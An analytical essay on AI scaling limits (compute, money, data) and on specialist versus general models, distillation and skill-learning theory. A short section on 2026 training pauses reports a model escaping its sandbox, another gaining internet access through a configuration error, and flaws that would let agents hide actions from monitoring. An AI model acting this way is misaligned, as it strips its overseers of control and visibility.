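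*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from an annual rate of $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's had passed $47 billion by May. Together these come to less than half of the $200 billion, but the two companies use only part of the world's AI compute. Their revenue at least tripled within a year, and another year of tripling would take it to about $260 billion. If their growth stalls, data centre owners will have trouble recovering their costs.

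The builders are also running out of their own cash. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders have filled such gaps so far, providing nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Broadcom, which profits from the chip sales, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the protected lenders accepted 5.75% interest, while those without protection demanded 8.5%. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is fair for programmes of $50 billion, but one ten times as large would need much more support from companies such as Broadcom.

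### How much text is left

The usual way of estimating the stock of public text comes from *Will we run out of data?*, which Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2022 and revised in 2024. The paper estimates the number of web pages and the average amount of text on each, then adjusts for poor text and for the possibility of training on the same text more than once. The revised version projected that training datasets would reach the size of the stock between 2026 and 2032.

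Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words (670 trillion tokens). *AI in 2030* puts the stock of public human text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and the largest that developers disclosed in spring 2025 had about 40 trillion tokens. At that rate, datasets would reach the low end of the range in spring 2026 and the high end in mid-2028, so a tenfold difference in the stock changes the date by only a little over two years.

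The amount of text a developer wants depends on the model's design. If the best ratio is r tokens per parameter, the usual approximation for training compute gives

tokens = √(compute × r ÷ 6)

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) points out that mixture-of-experts models raise the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters, the parameters a model uses for each token. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for its largest Llama 3 model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The best ratio is about three times as high for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, and about six times as high for one that uses a thirty-second.

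| Training compute (FLOP) | All parameters active (r = 40) | An eighth active (r = 120) | A thirty-second active (r = 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4's estimated total) | 58 trillion | 100 trillion | 141 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 163 trillion | 283 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 577 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,414 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 1,155 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,828 trillion |

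Developers can train on the same text repeatedly. Nesov cites a 2023 paper in which training on the same data about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. On that basis, 40 trillion good tokens can be nearly as useful as 200 trillion new ones. But the experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. One reader of the essay suggests that repeats are worth less in very large datasets, because these already contain the same facts in many wordings. Nesov replies that repeating good text can be better than adding poor new text. In the same paper, training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on all of it.

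### What synthetic and expert data can replace

Synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training, works best when something other than the model can check it. DeepSeek used perhaps tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems to train R1's reasoning, and the model generated trillions of tokens while attempting them. The checker added information the model didn't have by identifying which attempts were right. A laboratory can make very large amounts of data this way for mathematics and software.

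However, a model cannot learn from generated text the result of an unpublished experiment or how a particular hospital's patients responded to a drug. In fields where nobody can easily check an answer, another model has to judge it, and both may make the same mistakes. Video and images are another source of training data. *AI in 2030* estimates that they could increase the public stock tenfold or more, but it is uncertain how much they would improve the skills people want from a language model.

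Paid experts can write what the web lacks, but only in small quantities. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and writes 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per hour. A billion tokens would cost about $150 million, and a trillion about $150 billion. The same expert might need ten hours to write a hard problem with a reliable test for the answer, so 10,000 such problems would cost $10 million. Developers can therefore afford to pay experts for RL and fine-tuning data, but not for enough text to replace the web in pretraining.

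### Who benefits when data is scarce

Once every large laboratory has used the same public text, an organisation's own data, such as a bank's fraud records or a drug company's failed experiments, may help a model more with a particular task than trillions more tokens of web text. *AI in 2030* expects such data to matter most where training on other subjects helps a model little with the task, and where collecting the data takes special skills or equipment. AlphaFold met both conditions, because it depended on a database of protein structures that scientists had already measured in laboratories.

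But most fields have no such database. A small company that repairs ships' engines may have 2,000 reports, far too few to train a model from scratch, so it would have to fine-tune a general one. Data scarcity therefore hurts narrow models in such fields. And as with selected public text, the owner of private data can also give it to a large model, either to train on or to search while answering.

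### Nesov's argument for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov's essay begins with the hardware behind each generation of models. The run size in the last row is an extrapolation at the same rate:

| Year | Training system | Largest run (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 2 × 10²⁵ | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
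| 2028 | forecast | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |
| 2030 | same pace | 6 × 10²⁹ | $770 billion |

The computing power of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Better chips raised computing power per dollar by only 1.4-fold a year. The rest of the growth came from spending, which rose 2.35-fold a year. Nesov considers a $140 billion system borderline plausible, but thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

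If spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips improve. Compute would have risen about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but at 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Later models would also have no fresh supply of natural text, and RL can't compensate if it mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has already supplied. Nesov calls this limit on RL uncertain, but the argument about spending doesn't depend on it.

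Some readers accept the slowdown but expect it to be milder. One assumes that each year chip production keeps growing 1.3-fold and chips improve 1.2-fold, which gives 1.56-fold annual growth and shortens the 22 years to about 17. Chip makers could also cut their profit margins. Nesov answers that even removing margins worth 60% of a system's cost would give a one-time saving of less than three years. Another reader notes that developers take time to learn to use new hardware well, so progress might not slow obviously until 2031 or 2032.

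The hardware forecast for 2026 was about right, since 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H100s, which is the size of Colossus 2. The system forecast for 2028 would be equivalent to 15 million H100s, four times as many as Hyperion is due to have in January 2028. To reach 15 million by the end of 2028, a developer would need several sites or much faster construction.

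### The case that growth can last to 2030

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the largest run that each physical limit would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

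The last limit exists because each training step has to wait for the one before it. A developer can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount this helps little. Considering all the limits together, Sevilla's team judged that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible. That is 400 times Grok 4's estimated compute, and reaching it would require growth of three- to fourfold a year from July 2025, rather than fivefold.

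This forecast and Nesov's are closer than they look. If compute reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and then grows 1.4-fold a year, it reaches 10²⁹ in 2030, half of Epoch's figure. Different assumptions about training more than account for the remaining gap. Nesov assumes 16-bit arithmetic and runs of three and a half months. With Epoch's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and ten-month runs, Nesov's 2028 system could complete a run of nearly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The ten-month assumption now looks doubtful, because *AI in 2030* reports that frontier runs seem to have settled at around two months. Shorter runs need more chips and power at once to reach the same total compute.

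The main difference is about money. The 2024 analysis covers what is technically feasible and largely leaves aside whether anyone will pay for it. *AI in 2030* argues that investors will, because if revenue continued on its recent trend, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Nesov doesn't assume that revenue will keep up. Since then, revenue has grown at least as fast as Epoch expected, which makes the 2028 system more plausible.

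For the years after that date, Epoch's own work has moved towards Nesov's conclusion. You argues that once the leading laboratories have absorbed most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's present output. He thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. He doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, because companies would go on adding chips and improving their methods. Rapid growth in compute looks fairly likely until about 2028, and much less certain afterwards.

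A slowdown caused by limits on chips, power, data or money would weaken forecasts based on the large-model view, but it would not show that the scaling laws had failed. It would give buyers a reason to choose models that are cheaper to run, although specialist models also need chips and data.

### The training pauses of 2026

Compute can also sit idle for reasons unrelated to supply. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Anthropic wrote in August that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

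OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. The company resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both companies have since produced new models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which held the top two places on Epoch's ECI by 17 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

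At 15 points a year, 11 days of lost progress amounts to less than half a point on the ECI, which is smaller than the changes Epoch makes when it refits the index. A six-month pause would mean seven or eight points of lost progress, and someone who saw only the scores could mistake it for the end of scaling or a shortage of chips. Further pauses are possible. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

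## Specialised and general models compared on the same tasks

If growth in compute slowed, more buyers would turn to specialist models and would want to know how much quality they were giving up. Many published comparisons are unreliable guides to this because a developer has trained one model on the exact task in the test and given the other a short instruction, or has compared a new model with one that is two years old.

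### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison meets five conditions:

1. The models date from about the same time. At the eight-month halving time that Raffel cites, a two-year head start is worth a factor of eight in compute.
2. Their developers put similar effort into preparing them for the task, whether through training or careful prompting.
3. They use similar amounts of compute, both in training and in use. For a fine-tuned specialist, the training total includes the general model it started from.
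4. Neither model has seen the test items before.
5. The results cover reliability as well as accuracy.

To see why reliability matters, suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. One assigns low confidence to 20 of its answers, including all ten wrong ones, so a user can check those 20 and trust the rest. The other assigns the same confidence to every answer, so the user has to check all 100.

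Hardly any published comparison meets all five conditions. An unfair comparison can still help a buyer choosing between a small model it can train and a large one it can only prompt, but it is much weaker evidence about whether specialising beats scale.

### Specialists that general models overtook

In March 2023, Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text came from the company's financial documents, and it beat open models of similar size on financial tests. GPT-4 came out the same month. On ConvFinQA, a test made up of linked questions about the numbers in company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT 43%, according to Li and colleagues' *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). BloombergGPT was slightly better than GPT-4 at picking out names in financial agreements.

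BloombergGPT and GPT-4 came out at about the same time, but GPT-4 used far more compute. Training BloombergGPT on 569 billion tokens took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is roughly 120 times as much. In this comparison, training on financial text didn't make up for a gap of that size. Nobody trained a financial model with GPT-4's compute, so we can't tell how one would have done.

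Small financial models continue to appear. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that their 4-billion-parameter model outperforms seven open models of similar size on nine of ten financial benchmarks. Because they are designing a chip to run such models and the comparison is with similarly small models, the result provides little evidence about frontier models.

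In medicine, the lead has passed between specialised and general models several times. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a large general model fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of American licensing-exam questions, in May 2023. Six months later, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without changing any of its parameters. For each question, their program found similar questions in the MedQA training set and showed them to GPT-4 with reasoning GPT-4 had written earlier. It then asked the question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. GPT-4 therefore also used specialist data, which it received in its prompt.

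Google's Med-Gemini, another fine-tuned general model, reached 91.1% in spring 2024, a lead of about a dozen questions. That autumn OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% with a simple prompt. All of these models were large, so the question was whether to specialise a large model. Each advantage from specialising lasted only months.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more controlled comparison of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI gave o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming to make o1-ioi, which entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers also designed a procedure for the contest, in which the system split each problem into parts, wrote 10,000 programs for each part, grouped the programs by how they behaved on test inputs and submitted up to 50 per problem. o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions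 per problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

OpenAI's next general reasoning model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems with the normal 50 submissions and no hand-designed procedure. During RL, it had learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check a faster one. This result fits Sutton's history of AI very well. But o3 came later and had more than ten times o1's RL compute, and OpenAI reported no version of o3 with the same contest tuning, which might have scored even higher.

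In July 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, finishing one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, working from the ordinary text within the contest's time limit.

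The problems were different, neither company disclosed its compute, and Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. Aristotle, a specialised system from the start-up Harmonic, also performed comparably, solving five of the 2025 problems with proofs in Lean. Lean checks these proofs automatically, whereas OpenAI needed former medallists to grade its model's proofs, so Aristotle arguably still had the advantage in reliability.

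### Small models that beat larger ones

Relation extraction is one of the best recent cases for a small specialist. A model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them from a fixed list, such as "educated at". Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned five models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 labelled examples. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its reported relations that are right with the share of true relations that it finds. These are the averages over seven general benchmarks:

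| Model | Preparation | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Fine-tuned | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa, 125 million | Fine-tuned for each benchmark | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | List of allowed labels | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | List of allowed labels | 0.66 |

The best small models outscored the frontier models on all seven benchmarks, although the frontier models were much newer. However, the frontier models were given no worked examples, and GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning off, its default setting. The scoring also required the exact label, so on one benchmark a small model got no credit for answering "inception" where the answer key had "org:founded". Much of what fine-tuning teaches here is the conventions of a particular dataset, which a model can't work out from general knowledge.

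The small model had been trained on GPT-4o's way of labelling, which explains why the largest gap, 0.75 to 0.32, was on passages from novels that GPT-4o had labelled. On biographies labelled by people, the gap was 0.92 to 0.83. Almost a quarter of the biography test examples also appeared in the training data, but removing these duplicates barely changed the gap.

Christou and Tsoumakas didn't fine-tune a frontier model, which would have been the fairest comparison. Such a model might not have gained much from its size, since making the Qwen model six times larger did not improve its results on the general benchmarks, and RoBERTa, a 2019 design, did about as well as either version. These results strongly support the weak specialist claim for companies with enough labelled examples.

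The small models were fragile, though. One of the 30 fine-tuned versions scored zero because it wrote out reasoning instead of a label. Another fell to 0.28 because it mixed up the labels of different datasets. A 360-million-parameter model that had trained with two examples in each prompt dropped from 0.74 to 0.24 when the prompts had no examples.

#### An 8-billion-parameter model against a 402-billion one

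An agent with access to thousands of software tools has to choose the right ones for each request. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to do this. The model splits the request into steps, a search program finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one.

They first fine-tuned the models on examples written by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, then used RL. The reward for a plan is an F1 score with

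precision = matched steps ÷ all steps

recall = (1/N) × Σ (1/rank)

where N is the number of tools the request needs, and the sum adds up one over the search rank of each tool that a step finds. Suppose a request needs two tools and the model writes three steps. One step finds a needed tool in first place, another finds the second tool in second place, and the third finds nothing useful. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, and the reward is 0.71. The model therefore learns to avoid unnecessary steps and to word the others so that the search works.

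On 2,124 test requests from the ToolBench benchmark, the trained 8-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right set of tools 41.5% of the time, and a trained 1.7-billion-parameter model did so 37.6% of the time. Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters, reached 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods.

The result is less dramatic than the 50-fold difference in size suggests, because Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token, only about twice as many as the small model. Both base models date from April 2025, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but by October 2026 neither was near the frontier. Maverick also seems weak for its size. On another set of tools, called CRAFT, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.4% before any of this training, compared with Maverick's 47.9%.

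Maverick wrote the training examples and helped filter the answer key, so the small models may have learned the key's quirks from the training data. The trained 8-billion-parameter model still did better than Maverick on three sets of tools it hadn't trained on, which suggests that it learned a real skill. But 41.5% is still low, because an agent that selects the wrong tools for most requests needs something else to catch its mistakes.

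An earlier paper, *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), reports a pass rate of about 78% on ToolBench for a fine-tuned model with 350 million parameters, compared with 26% for ChatGPT. This result looks even more impressive than Zhou's but is weaker evidence, because the ChatGPT baseline was about two years old. The small model also can't be ranked against Zhou's on these figures, because a pass rate is a different measure from choosing exactly the right set of tools.

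#### Shopping carts and coloured grids

On very simple tasks, both kinds of model can get nearly everything right. Licardo and Tanković (2025), in *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to turn requests such as "delet 12 lip balms" into a fixed record of action, product and quantity. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 99%, while GPT-4.1 scored 100% with a few examples in its prompt.

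The test had only 100 items, so a score of 99% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 95% to 99.8%. In that range, a shop with 10,000 requests a day could get anywhere from 20 wrong carts to more than 500. GPT-4.1 had also generated the 3,000 examples for training and validation, so the task was probably neater than one built from real customers' requests. Storing the model's numbers in 5 bits each kept accuracy at 99%, but heavier compression lowered it to 89% in one 4-bit version and 60% in a 3-bit version.

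The smallest model to win one of these comparisons is a network with 7 million parameters that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described in *Less is More* (2025). It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The network has only two layers but uses them repeatedly. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, updates the notes several times, revises the draft and repeats the cycle.

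The tiny network solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 37% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But xAI's Grok 4 had already scored 67%, and general models have since passed 90%. The tiny network also trains on the example pairs of the test puzzles, with many rotated and recoloured copies of each. The contest's rules allow this, but it means the network has to train again before it can attempt a new puzzle, while a general model can attempt one without further training. The result is impressive evidence that very small models can do some kinds of reasoning, but it gives little reason to expect that specialists will hold the record.

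### Training on a field and training on a task

The small models that outperformed general models had been trained on the specific task being tested, whereas a "medical model" or "legal model" has usually been trained on a whole field.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version of the same model fine-tuned on medical data. Because the two models are the same size, the comparison isolates the effect of specialisation better than most. They took terms from patients' records and asked each model to choose the right definition from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

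The models then had to judge whether a term was jargon in its context. The general model was right 58.8% of the time and the medical model 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The general model alone answered 368 questions correctly, and the medical model alone answered 197. In 367 of the 368, the medical model had called an ordinary term jargon. It was also overconfident on both tests, especially when it was most sure, which would make such errors hard for a hospital to catch.

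UltraMedical's developers hadn't trained it to recognise jargon, so this isn't a failure at its intended job. But it shows that a buyer can't assume a medical model will be better at every medical task. The comparison covers only one pair of 8-billion-parameter models.

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, got better results from training on a field. They extracted 7.3 million medical documents from a collection of German web pages and continued pretraining three general models on them. They then merged each model with its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions. Average scores on four German medical tests rose in every case:

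| Model | Before | After training and merging |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9% | 74.9% |

The extra training halved the gap between the small Qwen model and the 24-billion-parameter model without that training. But the larger model also gained from the same documents, and when both were trained on them, the gap shrank only from 12.9 points to 9.7. On the hardest of the four tests, a set of translated licensing-exam questions, the specialised Qwen model scored 54% and the larger model without the extra training scored 69%. The adapted models also sometimes mixed languages and gave longer answers, which the multiple-choice scores don't measure.

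Christou and Tsoumakas tested the distinction between field and task more directly. They continued pretraining a model on about 80 million tokens of literature before fine-tuning it to label relations in literary texts. The extra pretraining raised its average F1 by 0.001. The base model's training data probably already included many of those novels, so the benefit could be larger in a field whose documents aren't on the web.

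### Protein structure and weather

General language models are barely competitive with specialised models at predicting protein structures or the weather. Protein structure models turn sequences of amino acids into positions in space, and weather models turn grids of temperature, pressure and wind into more grids. Very little of the information needed for either task exists as ordinary text.

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished structures, it came close to experimental accuracy on most of them. It also estimates how accurate each part of a prediction is. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind with about 37 million parameters, learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather. It beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

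AlphaFold's test was cleaner than most tests on text, because the answers weren't public when it made its predictions. GraphCast's developers tested it on weather from 2018, the year after its training data ended, although those records were already public. The main alternatives to both models were laboratory methods and physics simulations, so the results don't measure their advantage over a general model. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that physics-based forecasts were still more accurate than specialist AI models for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which are rare or absent in the training data.

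In practice, general models use specialised models as tools. Google's WeatherNext 2 supplies forecasts to the Gemini assistant. In a 2025 experiment called the Virtual Lab, agents based on GPT-4o designed new antibody fragments using AlphaFold and other protein software. The agents planned the work and wrote the code, while AlphaFold predicted the structures.

There is little sign so far that language models' abilities transfer to these skills, though a much larger model might learn them too. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three forecasting systems built around one, or replaced it with a simple layer. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved.

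Training one model on several related kinds of data seems to help. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and drug molecules. Microsoft's Aurora, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned from many sources of weather and climate data, and developers can fine-tune it to forecast air pollution or ocean waves. Making a model larger helps less reliably. On a standard benchmark of how mutations affect proteins, the 15-billion-parameter version of the ESM-2 protein model does slightly worse than the 650-million-parameter version.

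### Which kinds of work favour a specialist

One would expect specialists to do best when the answer has a fixed format, the inputs are narrow or the data is special, and general models to do best when the work needs open-ended reasoning. The cases mostly fit:

| Work | Fixed format | Narrow inputs | Special data | Open-ended reasoning | What the specialist trained on | Ahead in the latest comparison |
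|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping requests | Yes | Yes | No | No | Task | About equal |
| Relation labels | Yes | Yes | Labelling conventions | Little | Task | Small specialist |
| Choosing tools | Yes | Yes | Some | Some | Task | Small specialist, mostly |
| Protein structure, weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Task | Specialist |
| Medical jargon | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Field | General, narrowly |
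| Company reports | Mostly | No | Yes | Some | Field | General |
| Medical exams | Yes | No | No | Some | Field and exam questions | General |
| ARC puzzles | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Task | General |
| Contest programming | No | Yes | No | Yes | Task | General |
| Olympiad proofs | No | Yes | No | Yes | Task | About equal in 2025 |

A fixed format is not enough for a specialist to win, since medical exams and ARC puzzles both have one. The jargon test is harder to explain, because the specialist lost even though the test has a fixed format and narrow inputs and needs little reasoning. BloombergGPT also lost, despite having plenty of specialised data. Both models had trained on a field, so examples of the task itself seem to matter most. A company with 50,000 correctly labelled invoices is much better placed to beat a frontier model than one with 50,000 documents about accounting.

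In the tool-selection study, the trained 8-billion-parameter model's skill at choosing from a list carried over to new fields better than its skill at planning, which fits the pattern. On two of the new tool collections, every request needed only one tool, chosen from a list. The trained model beat Maverick on both, scoring 30% to Maverick's 16% on one and 69% to 48% on the other. On TaskBench, where it had to break unfamiliar requests into steps, it scored 73% and Maverick scored 81%.

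The evidence that general models are better at open-ended reasoning is weaker than it looks in the table, because the general models that won usually came later or had more compute. A specialist with equal resources might have stayed ahead, as Aristotle's result suggests. The evidence for small specialists is biased the other way, because researchers who study small models choose tasks on which they expect them to do well and seldom fine-tune the large model they compare against. These wins are useful to a buyer with a similar task, but counting them would overstate how much real-world work small specialists can do best.

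## Whether small models can lead or only follow large ones

In several of the comparisons that a small specialist won, the specialist had trained on examples written by a large general model. If developers usually get good small models this way, specialisation spreads abilities that a frontier model already has, and small models can't improve much until someone builds a better large one. The strong specialist claim requires small models that can surpass large ones without training on their output.

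### How a large model trains a small one

In distillation, a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student". The basic method is as follows:

1. Both models read the same text, and each gives a probability to every token that might come next.
2. The training program compares the two sets of probabilities. Ordinary pretraining would compare the student's probabilities only with the token that did come next.
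3. The program adjusts the student's parameters so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's. The teacher doesn't change.
4. It repeats this over billions of tokens.

For each token position, the student's loss is

loss = −Σ p_teacher(*a*) × ln p_student(*a*)

where the sum runs over every token *a* that the models know. Suppose the text reads "The nurse gave the patient" and the next word is "morphine". Ordinary training makes "morphine" more probable. A teacher might give "antibiotics" 50%, "morphine" 30% and "flowers" 1%, so the student also learns that antibiotics were likely and flowers weren't. Outsiders usually can't see a closed model's probabilities, so they train the student on text that the teacher has written.

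In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, measured how much a teacher model helps a student model trained on its outputs. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. Their fitted formula predicts a student's loss to within about 1% from the student's size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only by changing the teacher's loss, so two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one is much smaller and cheaper to run.

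A better teacher model produces a better student model only up to a point. Beyond that, the student can no longer imitate the teacher well and its loss rises, which researchers call the capacity gap. A developer making a very small model may therefore do better with a mediocre teacher than with a frontier one. Some students ended up with a lower loss than their teachers.

### When a teacher is worth having

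Busbridge and colleagues found that with enough text and compute, direct training always does at least as well as distillation. The amount needed rises with the size of the student model. Below that amount, distillation is more efficient if the teacher model already exists or will have other uses. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher would do better to train it directly.

The usual approximations for compute show why. Take a student with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, and a teacher with 8 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

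| Cost | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Training the teacher | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 9.9 × 10²¹ |

With the compute needed to train the teacher and then distill it, the developer could train the student directly on about 1.6 trillion tokens, 16 times as much text as distillation uses. If somebody else has already trained the teacher, distillation takes only as much compute as direct training on about 370 billion tokens.

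Distillation is cheap mainly because another developer has already paid to train the teacher. This supports the view that small models follow large ones, but only on cost, because a small model can reach the same loss without a teacher. The experiments measured loss on general web text, so they don't show whether a small model could learn long reasoning as well without a teacher as with one.

Distillation has produced some of its most striking gains in reasoning. In Epoch AI's data on models that fit on one gaming chip, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from September 2024 scored 26 on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index. Four months later, DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size, distilled from R1, that scored 41. Part of the gain came from the distilled model reasoning at length before answering.

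### Skills as separate units

A small model might not need a teacher if it could learn a narrow skill from narrow data, and the quantization model gives a reason to think it could. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first.

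Suppose the frequency with which text calls for the *n*-th most common skill is proportional to n^−(1+α). Each time the text needs a skill that the model lacks, the model pays a fixed penalty. After it has learned the first *n* skills, adding up the frequencies of all the others gives

reducible loss ∝ n^−α

If every skill takes up the same amount of capacity, the number of skills a model learns grows in proportion to its number of parameters, which gives the power law that Kaplan and Hoffmann found. With Hoffmann's exponent for parameters, α = 0.34, the thousandth most common skill comes up about 10,000 times less often than the most common one. A model then has to learn nearly eight times as many skills to halve its reducible loss. The theory also explains how a particular ability can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

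The theory would explain why a specialised model can be smaller. If contract law requires only a thousandth of the skills a large model has learned, a model with a thousandth of the parameters could in principle be just as good at contract law.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Michaud and colleagues confirmed it on toy datasets and tentatively found that the skills of real language models had roughly the frequencies it predicts. If learning each skill takes the same number of examples, the exponent for data should be α/(1+α). With the re-fitted Chinchilla value of 0.348 for α, this is 0.26, well below the fitted 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates the effect of further training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the theory by deriving the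 distribution of skills from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

A specialist model can also run out of examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training repeatedly on the same text and notes that repetition doesn't create new rare skills. If a law firm's small archive lacks examples of a rare skill, training a model on the archive ten times won't teach it that skill.

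### Skills that depend on other skills

Some skills build on others. A person who can't add, for example, will have trouble learning to calculate interest. The quantization model treats skills as independent, but Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested what happens when one skill depends on others.

Small networks received strings of 64 ones and zeros. In each of four basic tasks, the network had to determine whether a particular group of four digits contained an odd number of ones. A fifth task combined the four groups, so the answer depended on 16 digits. Extra digits at the start of the string indicated which task to do, but the network had to learn which digits mattered.

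Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the combined one, typically within 200 million examples. Of 40 trained on the combined task alone, none had learned it after 2 billion. Changing any one of the 16 digits reverses the answer, so a network that uses only 15 of them does no better than guessing, and its error doesn't fall as it gets closer to using them all. A network that has learned the basic tasks needs only to combine their four results. Networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task faster and more reliably than networks with one (27 of 40 against 19), which fits this explanation.

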